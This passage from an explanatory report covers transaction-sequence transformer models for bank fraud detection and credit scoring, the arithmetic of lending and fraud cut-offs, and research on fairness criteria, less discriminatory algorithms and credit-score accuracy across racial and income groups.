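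*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model from the Latin American digital bank Nubank. Visa's researchers have published at least two models, in *TransactionGPT* (2025) and *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025). *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fraud model from the payments company Ant International. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) presents an open model built on a public dataset.

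| Model | What it predicts | Baseline | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer, Braithwaite and colleagues | Being 65 days late, six months ahead | LightGBM, in production | AUC 1.25% higher | In use for over 100 million customers |
| *TransactionGPT* | Anomalous payments | Production model | 22.5% better on an undisclosed measure | Offline tests |
| TREASURE, Yeh and colleagues | Abnormal card behaviour | Deployed system | 111% better on an undisclosed measure | Offline tests; Visa is working towards deployment |
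| Antom's model, Han and colleagues | Card fraud | XGBoost, in production | Loss rate 37.9% lower | In use since June 2026 |
| EventGPT, Burakov | Purchases of four bank products | CatBoost on 114 hand-built variables | AUC 0.787 against 0.808 | Open research model |

The two Visa figures can't be compared, because the measures and possibly the baselines differ. A version of TREASURE that learned only to detect abnormal behaviour beat the deployed system by 96%. Training it to also predict details of the customer's next transaction, such as the merchant and amount, raised that version's score by about 8%, which brought the total improvement to 111%.

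I find Nubank's lending result more convincing than Revolut's, although the gain is only a tenth as large. The baseline was a LightGBM model with 291 variables, including credit bureau scores, trained on all 203 million rows. The test loans came from a different period than the training data, and Nubank's nuFormer model kept its lead over six further months of data. A gain of this size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81, which Braithwaite and colleagues describe as three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. Revolut's gain may be larger simply because its customers and products are different, but its size makes me wonder how good the old model was.

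Nubank also reports that deployment raised a "long-term surrogate metric" by 32%, but does not define the metric. Every customer in that market now gets the new model, so there is no comparison group for later defaults. Scoring them all takes about five hours a day on 60 data-centre GPUs, which is a lot of computing for an improvement of this size.

Hand-built variables remain useful in most of these systems. In a smaller Nubank test, removing the hand-built variables lowered the combined model's AUC by 2.83%, while removing the transaction histories lowered it by 0.96%. In *TransactionGPT*, versions without such variables scored 87% to 91% below the production model. A network given only the current payment and its hand-built variables outperformed the production model by 7.7%, so a good part of the 22.5% gain didn't require payment history.

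Leakage can also occur when a company works with its own data. Nubank discovered through automated checks that when customers repaid buy-now-pay-later purchases early, its system changed the timestamps of old transactions, which gave the model information about future events. Outsiders can't check the other companies' results for similar errors.

### Ant International's live test

Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that one of these models works in practice, because they ran a randomised experiment. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Ant randomly assigned payments to the new model, XGBoost or an older neural network that was also in production.

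For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the frauds for the new model, 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for XGBoost. After that, each model could intervene on the same share of payments, 0.5%. The share of money lost to chargebacks on Antom's card payments was 28.3% lower with the new model than with XGBoost, or 26.1% lower after adjusting for dates.

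The headline reduction of 37.9% covers all the payment businesses in the test and counts losses after subtracting the money Ant recovered through disputes. The reduction against the older neural network was 24.1%, which is still a lot of money and a fairer measure of progress for a company that already had both systems.

These figures could change as more chargebacks arrive, because Ant counted only those received by 25 October, 11 days after the experiment ended, and many arrive months after the payment. The figures might also have been different if Ant had randomised customers rather than payments, since a thief whom one model blocked could try again and reach another. Han and colleagues describe a case where someone changed cards, then devices, and succeeded two minutes after the first attempt. They give no margins of error for the live results. The experiment also doesn't isolate the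 effect of pretraining, because it compares complete systems, and the new one has about 7 billion parameters and uses links between customers.

### Fewer labelled frauds

Pretraining seems to reduce the number of labelled frauds a model needs. Han and colleagues trained their network with between 1% and 100% of the available labels, once after pretraining and once from scratch. In two groups of merchants, the pretrained network with 25% of the labels beat the network trained from scratch with all of them. The pretrained network's recall among the riskiest 0.5% of payments was 8.3% against 7.8% in one group and 10.2% against 8.1% in the other.

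The effect was much larger at AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service with only 732 frauds in its training data.

| AlipayHK | Recall, 10% of labels | Recall, all labels |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Pretrained | 27.8% | 28.3% |

The pretrained network did far better with roughly 73 frauds than the network without pretraining did with ten times as many. Adding the remaining frauds hardly improved the pretrained network. These results are averages of three training runs, which varied considerably. In a related test, a network pretrained on another group's payments had a higher average precision with 10% of the labels than with 25%, but the difference is probably noise.

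The experiment's main weakness is that its comparison left out gradient boosting on hand-built variables, which a company with 73 labelled frauds would normally use instead of training a large network from scratch. AlipayHK also had 16 million past events to draw on, so only its labels were scarce.

None of the companies reports a similar experiment with few defaults. nuFormer's lead over LightGBM kept growing as Nubank increased its labelled data from 5 million to 100 million rows, but that result is irrelevant to a lender with 200 defaults. Revolut's results hint that pretraining may help when data is scarce, since it helped most on the task with very little data, predicting whether customers would open a message about an unfinished credit application.

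A small lender can't simply use another bank's pretrained model. Burakov points out that the tokens stand for one bank's own event types and codes, and the amount buckets come from its own customers, so the weights are of little use elsewhere. *ID2Pattern* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Ant International, solves part of this problem by replacing each card or device number with a description of when it first appeared in the customer's history and how often it has appeared since. A familiar card on a new device is then described the same way at any company. The method improved results by 4.1% on Ant's data and by an average of 8.8% on six public datasets, and it worked equally well when every card and device was new to the model. Merchant codes and transaction types would still need a shared vocabulary.

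### A check on public data

EventGPT is the only model here that outsiders can test, because Burakov released its code, weights and prepared data. The data cover 100,224 clients of one bank, and pretraining takes about two hours on a single modest GPU.

Logistic regression on EventGPT's embeddings predicted product purchases less well than CatBoost did on hand-built variables (see the table of models). Averaging the two approaches' rankings, with a few customer details and event counts added on EventGPT's side, raised the AUC from 0.808 to 0.824. The same combination without EventGPT gained only about 0.004, so the pretrained EventGPT model accounted for about 0.012 of the gain. That contribution is close to Nubank's result in relative terms. It supports the modest claim that a pretrained model adds something to good variables, but not that it can replace them.

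Burakov also used EventGPT without any labels. After pretraining, the model can estimate the probability that a customer's next event will be of a given kind. For five kinds of transaction that a customer might make for the first time in the following month, these estimates had AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.92. CatBoost needed 50 to 400 labelled examples of the outcome to do as well. But a simple calculation from past event sequences and recent activity, with no neural network, reached 0.79 to 0.88. Using EventGPT this way also works only for outcomes that appear in the event history. A missed loan payment might qualify, but the dataset has no labels for fraud or financial distress, so it can't be used to test predictions of either.

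Han and colleagues made another public comparison, using artificial card payments from IBM. Average precision was 0.383 for their Antom model, 0.341 for PRAGMA and 0.216 for TransactionGPT. They ran the rival models themselves and did not test boosted trees. Among the riskiest 0.1% of payments, PRAGMA caught slightly more fraud than the Antom model.

### Customer groups and reasons for decisions

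The main evaluations of these six models don't break accuracy down by sex, age or ethnicity. Nubank gives results for two markets and Ant for separate businesses, but predictions could still be worse for some customers even when the average improves. Nubank mentions that some customers have no transaction history, and separate nuFormer results for them would be especially useful.

Banks and card networks also report little about explaining individual decisions. Han and colleagues looked at 2,880 payment histories and found that their model's embeddings mostly separated thieves who were evading controls from those who were building up a normal-looking account. This helps investigators understand fraud, but it doesn't explain why the model blocked a particular payment. Nubank found that accuracy didn't fall when it removed 90% of the hand-built transaction variables that nuFormer had made redundant,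 but those were the variables a loan officer could have read.

Wu and Huang argue in *CADENCE* (2026) that embeddings are too opaque for credit policy. Their employer, the small-business lender Slope, had only 47 million transactions, so they built a model with 2.7 million parameters that predicts when each of a business's customers or suppliers will next pay or be paid, and how much. These forecasts feed into an ordinary credit model. In a test on past applications, replacing Slope's previous method of detecting regular payments with these forecasts would have let it approve 18.2% more businesses at the same loss rate. An analyst can check the forecasts against actual payments, but the credit model that uses them still needs its own explanation.

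## What theory says about cut-offs, error costs and fairness criteria

After estimating an applicant's PD, a bank must choose a cut-off, and the most profitable one depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Any cut-off can also spread the mistakes unevenly between groups of customers. Several popular definitions of fairness each rule out some of this unevenness, but no score can satisfy all of them except in special cases.

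### The cut-off for a loan

Suppose the bank expects to earn €600 on the €8,000 loan from the first example if the customer repays, and to lose €6,000 if she defaults. Its expected profit from lending is

(1 − PD) × 600 − PD × 6,000

Refusing her earns nothing, so the bank should lend if this is above zero, which means

PD < margin / (margin + loss) = 600 / 6,600 = 9.1%

The bank can expect to earn €204 from the loan at a PD of 6% and to lose €324 at a PD of 14%. The PD has to cover the same period as the margin and the loss, so a bank that used a twelve-month PD for four-year loans would approve too many of them.

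Because a default costs ten times as much as a good loan earns, the bank should be willing to turn away up to ten good payers to avoid one defaulter. Under this rule, the bank would refuse the two riskiest groups in the earlier table of 1,000 loans. It would give up €98,400 on the 164 people who would have repaid and save €216,000 on the 36 who would not. This leaves the bank €117,600 better off, even with a precision of only 18%, meaning that 18% of the people refused would have defaulted.

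The formula assumes that the bank has enough money to lend to everyone below the cut-off. If it doesn't, refusing one applicant frees money for another. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) therefore subtracts the expected profit on an average replacement applicant from the cost of refusing a good payer. If the replacement has a PD of 5%, that profit is €270, so refusing a good payer costs €330 instead of €600, and the cut-off falls to about 5%.

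### The cut-off for a payment

For a card payment, let p be the probability of fraud and c the cost of blocking an honest payment. Approving the payment costs the bank p × amount on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c. Blocking is cheaper if

p > c / (c + amount)

With c = €5, the cut-off is 4.8% for a payment of €100 and 0.5% for one of €1,000. The bank should therefore stop a €1,000 payment even when it is 99% sure that the payment is legitimate. This makes more sense if stopping the payment only means asking the customer to confirm it.

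*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different rule. It assumes the bank also has to contact the cardholder when the payment is fraudulent, so an alert always costs c. The cut-off becomes c / amount, which is 5% for €100 and 0.5% for €1,000, and the bank never blocks a payment smaller than c. The rule is the same as raising an alert whenever p × amount exceeds c, which explains why Wu's detector covered so much more stolen money when he sorted alerts by score times amount.

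Höppner and colleagues judge a whole detector by taking the value of the frauds it catches, subtracting the cost of all its alerts, and dividing by the total stolen. The earlier detector with a precision of 23% caught 1,530 of 1,700 frauds and raised 6,520 alerts. If each fraud were worth €100 and each alert cost €5, the detector would save 71% of the stolen money after alert costs.

*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a rule based only on the amount of one payment may miss the first small frauds on a stolen card. If a thief tests a card with a €2 purchase and then spends €900, missing the first purchase costs far more than €2. The bank could instead base the rule on the loss it expects on the card.

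### When the probabilities are wrong

Both rules need calibrated probabilities. If a model doubles every PD, a cut-off of 9.1% excludes everyone with a true PD above about 4.5%, so the bank refuses people with a true PD of 5%, who would have earned it €270 each on average. If the model halves every PD, the bank lends to people with a true PD of up to 18.2%, and can expect to lose about €600 on each of the riskiest borrowers.

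A lender with a single cut-off can work around such errors by trying several cut-offs on past loans and keeping the most profitable, because the errors don't change the ranking of applicants. This is harder for fraud, where the cut-off varies with the amount. Suppose a bank trains its detector on data that are half fraud, although the real rate is 0.2%, and doesn't correct the scores. The estimated odds of fraud are then 499 times too high. A €1,000 payment crosses the 0.5% cut-off if its true probability of fraud is above about 1 in 100,000, so the bank would block nearly all such payments.

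### Costs to customers

The €600 is the bank's loss from refusing a good payer. The formula ignores her own loss, which might be a higher interest rate elsewhere or going without a car she needs for work. Similarly, Höppner and colleagues set c to the administrative cost of an alert, though they note a bank could add a cost for the cardholder's inconvenience. Raising c from €5 to €25 would raise the cut-off for a €100 payment from 4.8% to 20%.

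Lending can also hurt the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) assume that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. By the same arithmetic as for the bank, a loan raises the expected score if the PD is below 75 / 225, or 33%. A bank with a cut-off of 9.1% therefore refuses many people whose expected scores would rise, but lending to people with a PD of 40% would lower theirs. Credit-score points are a crude measure of welfare, and the model includes no harm from being refused.

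### Three definitions of fairness

Most of the debate about fair credit scores involves three criteria:

- Equal approval rates, also called demographic parity: the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds: the bank refuses the same share of good payers in each group and approves the same share of future defaulters. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the good payers.
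- Calibration within groups: of the people with a given PD, the share who default matches that PD in every group.

Suppose a score sorts applicants into a low band with a probability of default (PD) of 5% and a high band with a PD of 30%. The bank's cut-off is a PD of 9.1%, so it approves only the low band. Group A has 80% of its members in the low band and group B has 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
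|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Low band, approved | 800 (760 repay, 40 default) | 400 (380 repay, 20 default) |
| High band, refused | 200 (140 would repay, 60 would default) | 600 (420 would repay, 180 would default) |
| Share of good payers refused | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups and the bank applies the same cut-off to everyone, yet it refuses 52.5% of B's good payers and only 15.6% of A's. This happens because more of B's members are in the high band, where most people would repay. Much worse ranking in B doesn't explain the gap, since the score's AUC is 0.69 in B and 0.72 in A.

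The bank could equalise approval rates at 80% by lending to 400 high-band members of B. It would expect to lose €1,380 on each loan, which would turn its profit of €324,000 into a loss of €228,000. Refusing half of A's low-band applicants would be much cheaper. That would equalise approval rates at 40% and leave a profit of €216,000, but it would help nobody in B. Lending more to B would be cheaper only if A were more than about five times as large as B.

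### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups generally conflicts with equal errors. They compared average scores instead of error rates at one cut-off, so the result holds wherever the bank sets its cut-off. Equal errors here means that good payers have the same average PD in both groups, and so do defaulters. The example fails both conditions, since good payers average 8.9% in A and 18.1% in B, and defaulters average 20% in A and 27.5% in B.

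The proof is short. In one group, let b be the default rate, x the average PD of good payers and y the average PD of defaulters. If the score is calibrated, the group's average PD equals its default rate:

b = yb + x(1 − b)

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the default rates must be the same too. The exception is a perfect model, with x = 0 and y = 1, which makes the left side 0/0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the model never makes a mistake.

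Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' default rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to a loan officer's judgment as well as to a neural network.

Calibration is compatible with some kinds of equality between groups. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated in two groups and have the same AUC in both.

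### Arguments for each criterion

Calibration ensures that a score means the same thing for everyone. If 12% of B's members with a PD of 9% defaulted, a lender would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that using a miscalibrated score is equivalent to using the wrong cut-off for some people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because they depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group, including people far from the cut-off. The 52.5% in the example comes from the number of B's members with a high PD, even though the bank applies the same standard to everyone.

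However, a careless model can also be calibrated. If the bank threw away its data on B and gave every member a PD of 20%, the score would still be calibrated, but the bank would refuse all of them, including the 400 in the low band. *Fairness in machine learning* treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

A test for equal error rates would detect the problem at that bank immediately, since the bank would be refusing all of B's good payers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes a similar argument. It argues that the lender should bear the cost of poor predictions because the lender, unlike the applicants, can collect better data. A perfect model would also pass the paper's test. But meeting it usually requires different cut-offs for different groups, which may be open to legal challenge, and equalised odds can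 require the bank to decide some cases at random. To check it, the bank also has to know which refused applicants would have repaid.

A bank can check whether approval rates are equal across groups without using repayment data, which is useful if past lending has distorted that data. But Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could meet this criterion by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The criterion also rules out a perfect model if default rates differ between the groups.

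Equal approval rates can also harm the people they are meant to help. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, equal approval rates led it to lend to so many risky black applicants that the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, the average didn't fall. Equal opportunity didn't lower it in either case. Liu and colleagues also found that such harm is less likely if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay.

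Hardt and colleagues used the same scores to estimate what each criterion would cost a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for all races, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with equal approval rates. Real costs could be quite different, because the lender was hypothetical and people were treated as defaulters if they defaulted on any of their accounts.

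The criteria also can't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues describe one score that uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and another that uses only income, which differs between groups. Most people would find the first more objectionable, but the statistics on groups, scores and repayment can be identical for both, so no test based on those statistics alone can distinguish them.

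### Equally accurate models

A bank may be able to narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy, because models with the same number of errors can make them on different people. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model refuses two of the creditworthy women and judges everyone else correctly, so the bank approves three men and one woman. Another refuses one creditworthy man and one creditworthy woman instead, so the bank approves two of each. Both models are right about eight of the ten applicants, and both lead to four good loans.

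Changing the random seed, the training sample or the choice of variables can produce such alternatives. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on samples of 3,000 records from public data on mortgages, income and employment. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. They measured both the gap and accuracy on the full datasets, so the spread isn't just noise from small test samples.

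*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests comparing different families of models as well, such as logistic regression and gradient boosting, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

### A duty to search for alternatives

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that American law should require lenders to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. As they describe the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can defend a practice that burdens a protected group by showing a business need, but the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need. Black and colleagues want lenders to show that they made a reasonable search for such alternatives before they can call their models necessary. A lender already has the data and compares many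 models during development, so measuring disparity as well takes little extra work. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to search for alternatives.

They say a lender should follow established good practice, bear reasonable costs and do more if the disparity is larger, but need not search without limit. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule under which the lender keeps retraining until it can show, with high probability, that the expected benefit of one more model is below the cost of training it. In their experiments, the expected gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Training each model cost about $0.00004, so a small lender could hardly cite computing costs as a reason not to search, although larger datasets would cost more.

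The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different variables and settings, the monitor found several models that reduced the gap and whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably and declined to adopt the approach. Even when a search finds models that reduce the gap, a lender and a monitor can disagree about what counts as equally accurate.

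Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that, unless the original model is already extremely good, another model exists with equal approval rates and at least the same value to the lender. In the two-band example, a lender that knew who would repay would earn €1,020,000, or €960,000 if it refused 100 of A's good payers to equalise approval rates. The two-band score earns €324,000, so a more profitable model with equal approval rates exists in principle, but it may require knowing in advance who will repay. Using only the two bands, the best policy with equal approval rates earns €216,000. Laufer and colleagues warn that an alternative may exist but be hard to find.

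They also show that finding the exact least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. This is a weak defence for a lender, because they prove that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to that model as it liked.

A more serious problem is that an improvement can vanish on new data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that approves only those who repaid in an old dataset but approves everyone in a new one. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for lending. They conclude that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future, not just how it performs on existing data.

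The same problem can mislead an honest lender. Suppose 100 retrained models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and measuring them on a small test set adds an independent random error to each, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured gap would typically be about 5 points. A lender who chose that model would then find a gap of 10 points among new applicants.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search. They retrained a model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap on evaluation data, and measured it on separate test data. On Adult, a large dataset for predicting income, the gap narrowed for every type of model, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Random forests also became slightly more useful by the study's measure, while logistic regression became less useful. On a much smaller set of German loans, no change was statistically significant, partly because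 the original gap was tiny. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the test data at most 1.75% of the time, barely better than picking one of the 100 at random.

Black and colleagues also want lenders to check improvements on unseen data, so these results don't refute the proposed duty. But they do make the duty harder to carry out when there are few defaults, because the margin of error on a model's accuracy is then wide. Under a standard like the Upstart monitor's, a model that is clearly worse at predicting default could then pass. More data would make the comparison more reliable, but Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less when the training sample is larger, so a big lender would gain less from retraining alone.

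## Studies of real lending records

In the example of groups A and B, the bank knew who would repay and which group each applicant belonged to. Researchers working with real records often know neither. Most of the evidence below comes from American mortgages, partly because US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race and ethnicity and report the answers. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about these for most other consumer loans.

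### Replacing logistic regression in the mortgage market

A more accurate model lowers some people's predicted probability of default (PD) and raises others'. Suppose a scorecard gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 5% each, and a more flexible model gives 600 of them a PD of 3% and the other 400 a PD of 8%. The average is still 5%, but a lender that prices by risk would charge the 600 less and the 400 more. If 70% of the white borrowers but only 40% of the Black borrowers are among the 600, the average PD falls to 4.5% for white borrowers and rises to 6% for Black borrowers, even if the model uses no data on race.

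In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for this effect in records of more than nine million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted defaults with logistic regression and with machine learning, then compared each borrower's two predicted probabilities of default. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of a competitive credit market based on these predictions, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

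A flexible model could produce this result in two ways. It could capture real patterns that a logistic regression misses, such as high card balances mattering more for new customers. Or it could infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted variables, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation, and use race to predict default.

To separate the effect of guessing race from the effect of flexibility, they also trained models that included race. If machine learning gained mainly by guessing race, giving race to the logistic regression should produce much of the same gain. Any further improvement from switching to a flexible model that also has race must come from flexibility, because both models have the same information. They attributed the changes in interest rates mainly to flexibility. The exact split depends on whether race or flexibility comes first in the calculation, but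 they note in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that the order doesn't affect the qualitative result. Deleting variables that stand in for race would therefore probably do little to stop the rate gaps from widening.

The same summary reports that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get approved. This can happen even as the new model raises rates for some of those groups' existing borrowers. Suppose the scorecard gives some applicants a PD of 12%. With a cut-off of 9.1%, the bank refuses them all. If a better model separates them into half with a PD of 6% and half with a PD of 18%, the bank can approve the first half. A group with many members just above the old cut-off could gain approvals this way.

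The finding about approvals is weaker than the one about rates. The records cover only mortgages granted in the years after the financial crisis, when lenders were cautious, so they provide little evidence of whether applicants above the cut-off would repay. Both findings are also predictions about what lenders would do with the new model, because Fuster and colleagues didn't observe any lender switching to it.

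### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

Fuster and colleagues compared different models on the same data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked how much the data limit any model. They linked anonymised credit-bureau records on 50 million Americans to property deeds and a marketing database, and studied people who applied for a mortgage between 2009 and 2016. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, had predicted default in the 24 months after the application.

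There was no mortgage to observe for refused applicants, so Blattner and Nelson used their other debts and counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line as a defaulter. About 91% of refused applicants had some other credit product, so this method covers most of the people whose outcomes ordinary reject inference can only estimate.

Default on other debts is a loose proxy for mortgage delinquency. Among approved applicants, for whom both outcomes are known, only 42% of those who defaulted on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage. People who did both made up 35% of all who fell behind on a mortgage.

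By this measure, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for everyone else. Both gaps are larger than the 0.049 gap between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression in the credit benchmark.

The scoring model could be the cause, because most of its training data come from non-minority borrowers. It may learn patterns that fit them best, and American law forbids using race to correct for this. To test this explanation, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using 219 credit-report variables for the machine-learning models and 35 for logistic regression. They trained one model for all applicants, separate models for each group, and a joint model that gave the groups equal weight.

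| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.839 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

XGBoost ranked applicants in every group much more accurately than VantageScore did, and it ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked non-minority ones. But the gaps in accuracy between groups narrowed by less than 0.01, and training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight made almost no further difference. Blattner and Nelson compared the separate models using SHAP and found that the models relied on similar variables in similar ways. The same warning signs seem to predict default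 in each group, so separate models added little.

### Short records and past defaults

VantageScore was less accurate for applicants with little in their credit files. Its AUC was 0.72 for those with one or two accounts on record and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. The score was also less accurate for people who had once been at least 90 days overdue, with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for people with clean records.

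To find out how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file. A file was thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history, and they divided the thicker files by whether they included a mortgage. They then divided each of these three types by whether the worst past default was none, mild or severe. The average gap in AUC between groups A and B splits into two sums over the nine types:

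gap = Σ (share in A − share in B) × average AUC + Σ (AUC in A − AUC in B) × average share

The first sum is the part of the gap due to the groups having different kinds of file, and the second is the part due to the score working less well for one group even among files of the same kind. Differences in the kind of file accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap between non-minority and minority applicants, or 46%, and for about 53% of the 0.066 gap by income. The calculation is approximate because an overall AUC isn't a simple average of the AUCs for each kind of file.

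Thin files explain the income gap better than the racial one. About 69% of low-income applicants had thin files, compared with 33% of higher-income applicants. The shares were 43% for minority applicants and 30% for non-minority applicants, and about the same share of each group had thin files with no past default (14% and 15%). The two groups differed mainly in thin files that also recorded a severe default, which 24% of minority applicants and 11% of non-minority applicants had. Adding more accounts to those files might help, but the default is also a problem.

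The remaining racial gap was widest among people with clean records, for whom the score had to predict a first default. Among thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants, a gap of 0.075. Among thin files with a severe default, the gap was 0.023.

Blattner and Nelson considered whether minority borrowers might have earlier defaults that the bureau never recorded, for instance on payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Adding payday-loan records to their models didn't narrow the gap. Another possible explanation is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, so a first default depends more on events that past payments can't predict. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but if the explanation is right, even a long and complete credit history wouldn't fully close the gap.

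The shortage of data can also sustain itself. When a lender refuses an applicant with an uninformative file, the file doesn't gain the repayment record that would have made it more informative, and the next lender has the same difficulty.

### How many more people a better score would admit

A less accurate score doesn't necessarily lower a group's approval rate. To estimate the effect, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines the score with its other information and with what it knows about the applicant's group. If we leave out the other information, the lender's best estimate of risk is

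estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, with w = V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of true risk within the group and N is the variance of the error in the score. The lender gives a noisier score less weight and treats the applicant more like an average member of her group, which hurts safe applicants from riskier groups.

With the estimated variances, w is 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise w for minority applicants to 0.97. In the full simulation, which includes the lender's other information, equal precision raised minority approvals from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants. Mistaken refusals of minority applicants fell from 9.7% to 6.0%.

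The approval rate for low-income applicants rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. Mistaken refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%, while mistaken approvals fell. Blattner and Nelson say in their summary that equal precision would cut disparities in approval for disadvantaged groups by about half, but this is true only of the racial gap. Their estimates suggest that low-income applicants gained little because they differ much less from one another in true risk than higher-income applicants do, which makes them hard to rank even with a fairly precise score. Equalising the precision would raise w only from 0.90 to 0.93.

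Blattner and Nelson also simulated a lender that used only the credit score. Mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. Information outside the score, such as the applicant's debts relative to income or a loan officer's knowledge, seems to matter most for applicants whose scores are least accurate. A bank that automates lending by dropping this information could make access to credit less equal, even if the score is unbiased.

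These simulations depend on the default rate among borrowers who were barely approved. Blattner and Nelson estimated this from the timing of official examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a US law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks make more loans in those areas just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among barely approved borrowers is about 30%.

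The method is clever, but its estimates are imprecise. The estimated default rate at the edge of approval was 6.9% for minority borrowers, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, and 13.8% for low-income borrowers, with a margin of about 15 points. Blattner and Nelson advise more caution about the low-income results. They had to infer race from names and addresses and use a credit bureau's estimates of income. Their simulation assumes a more precise score, so it estimates the value of better data but doesn't show how a lender could get such data.

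### Information from outside the credit file

If the main problem is a lack of data, new information should help people with thin files more than a new algorithm does. Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, tested this with records from a large American online lending platform whose model uses education, employment and other variables that traditional scores leave out. They compared the platform's decisions with those of a "traditional model" used for regulatory reporting.

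According to the later journal version of *Invisible Primes*, the platform approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would reject, and offered them lower rates. People with thin files and low scores but a low risk of default benefited most, mainly because of the additional data. A more sophisticated model brought further gains where the credit report was already extensive. This fits Blattner and Nelson's results well, since an algorithm can find more patterns in a long file but can't supply the data missing from a short one.

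Di Maggio and colleagues used variation in who got credit that was unrelated to borrowers' circumstances, and found that borrowers' finances improved after they got it. They also report higher returns for the platform, so the wider access doesn't appear to have been charity or careless lending.

The size of the effect is less certain. In February 2022, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the traditional model would make rejection 60% more likely, and by December their estimate was 70%. These are relative increases, so if the platform rejected 30% of applicants, the traditional model would reject 48% or 51%. But the traditional model's decisions were hypothetical. A real bank with the same credit file might also have looked at the applicant's current account, in which case the platform's advantage would be smaller.

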